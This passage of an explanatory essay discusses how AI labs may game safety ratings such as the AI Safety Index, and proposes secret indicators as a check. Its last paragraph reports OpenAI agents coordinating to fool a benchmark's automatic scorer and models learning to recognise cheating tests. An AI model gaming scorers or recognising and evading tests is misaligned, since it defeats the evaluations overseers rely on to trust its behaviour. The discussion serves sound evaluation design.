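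Once a grade affects a lab's reputation or sales, the lab has a reason to work on whatever the rater counts. Seven companies appear in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, and six of them scored higher the second time. For example, OpenAI rose from 2.10 to 2.28 and Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01. Yet by July 2026, four of those six had weakened or voided pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index. The higher scores could still reflect real progress, and the Institute also changed its indicators between editions.

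A rater can look for this kind of gaming by keeping some indicators secret. If a lab's score on 30 published indicators rises from 50% to 80% while its score on ten secret ones stays at 50%, the lab has probably worked on the scorecard more than on safety. Similarly, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in labs' training data. The drawback of secret indicators is that a lab can't challenge its marks on them. The rater could reduce this problem by publishing the secret indicators after each edition and writing new ones for the next.

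AI models can game tests too. Before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer, according to Faisal. If a lab trains its next model to do well on a public test of cheating, the score would improve whether the model became more honest or only learned to recognise the test.
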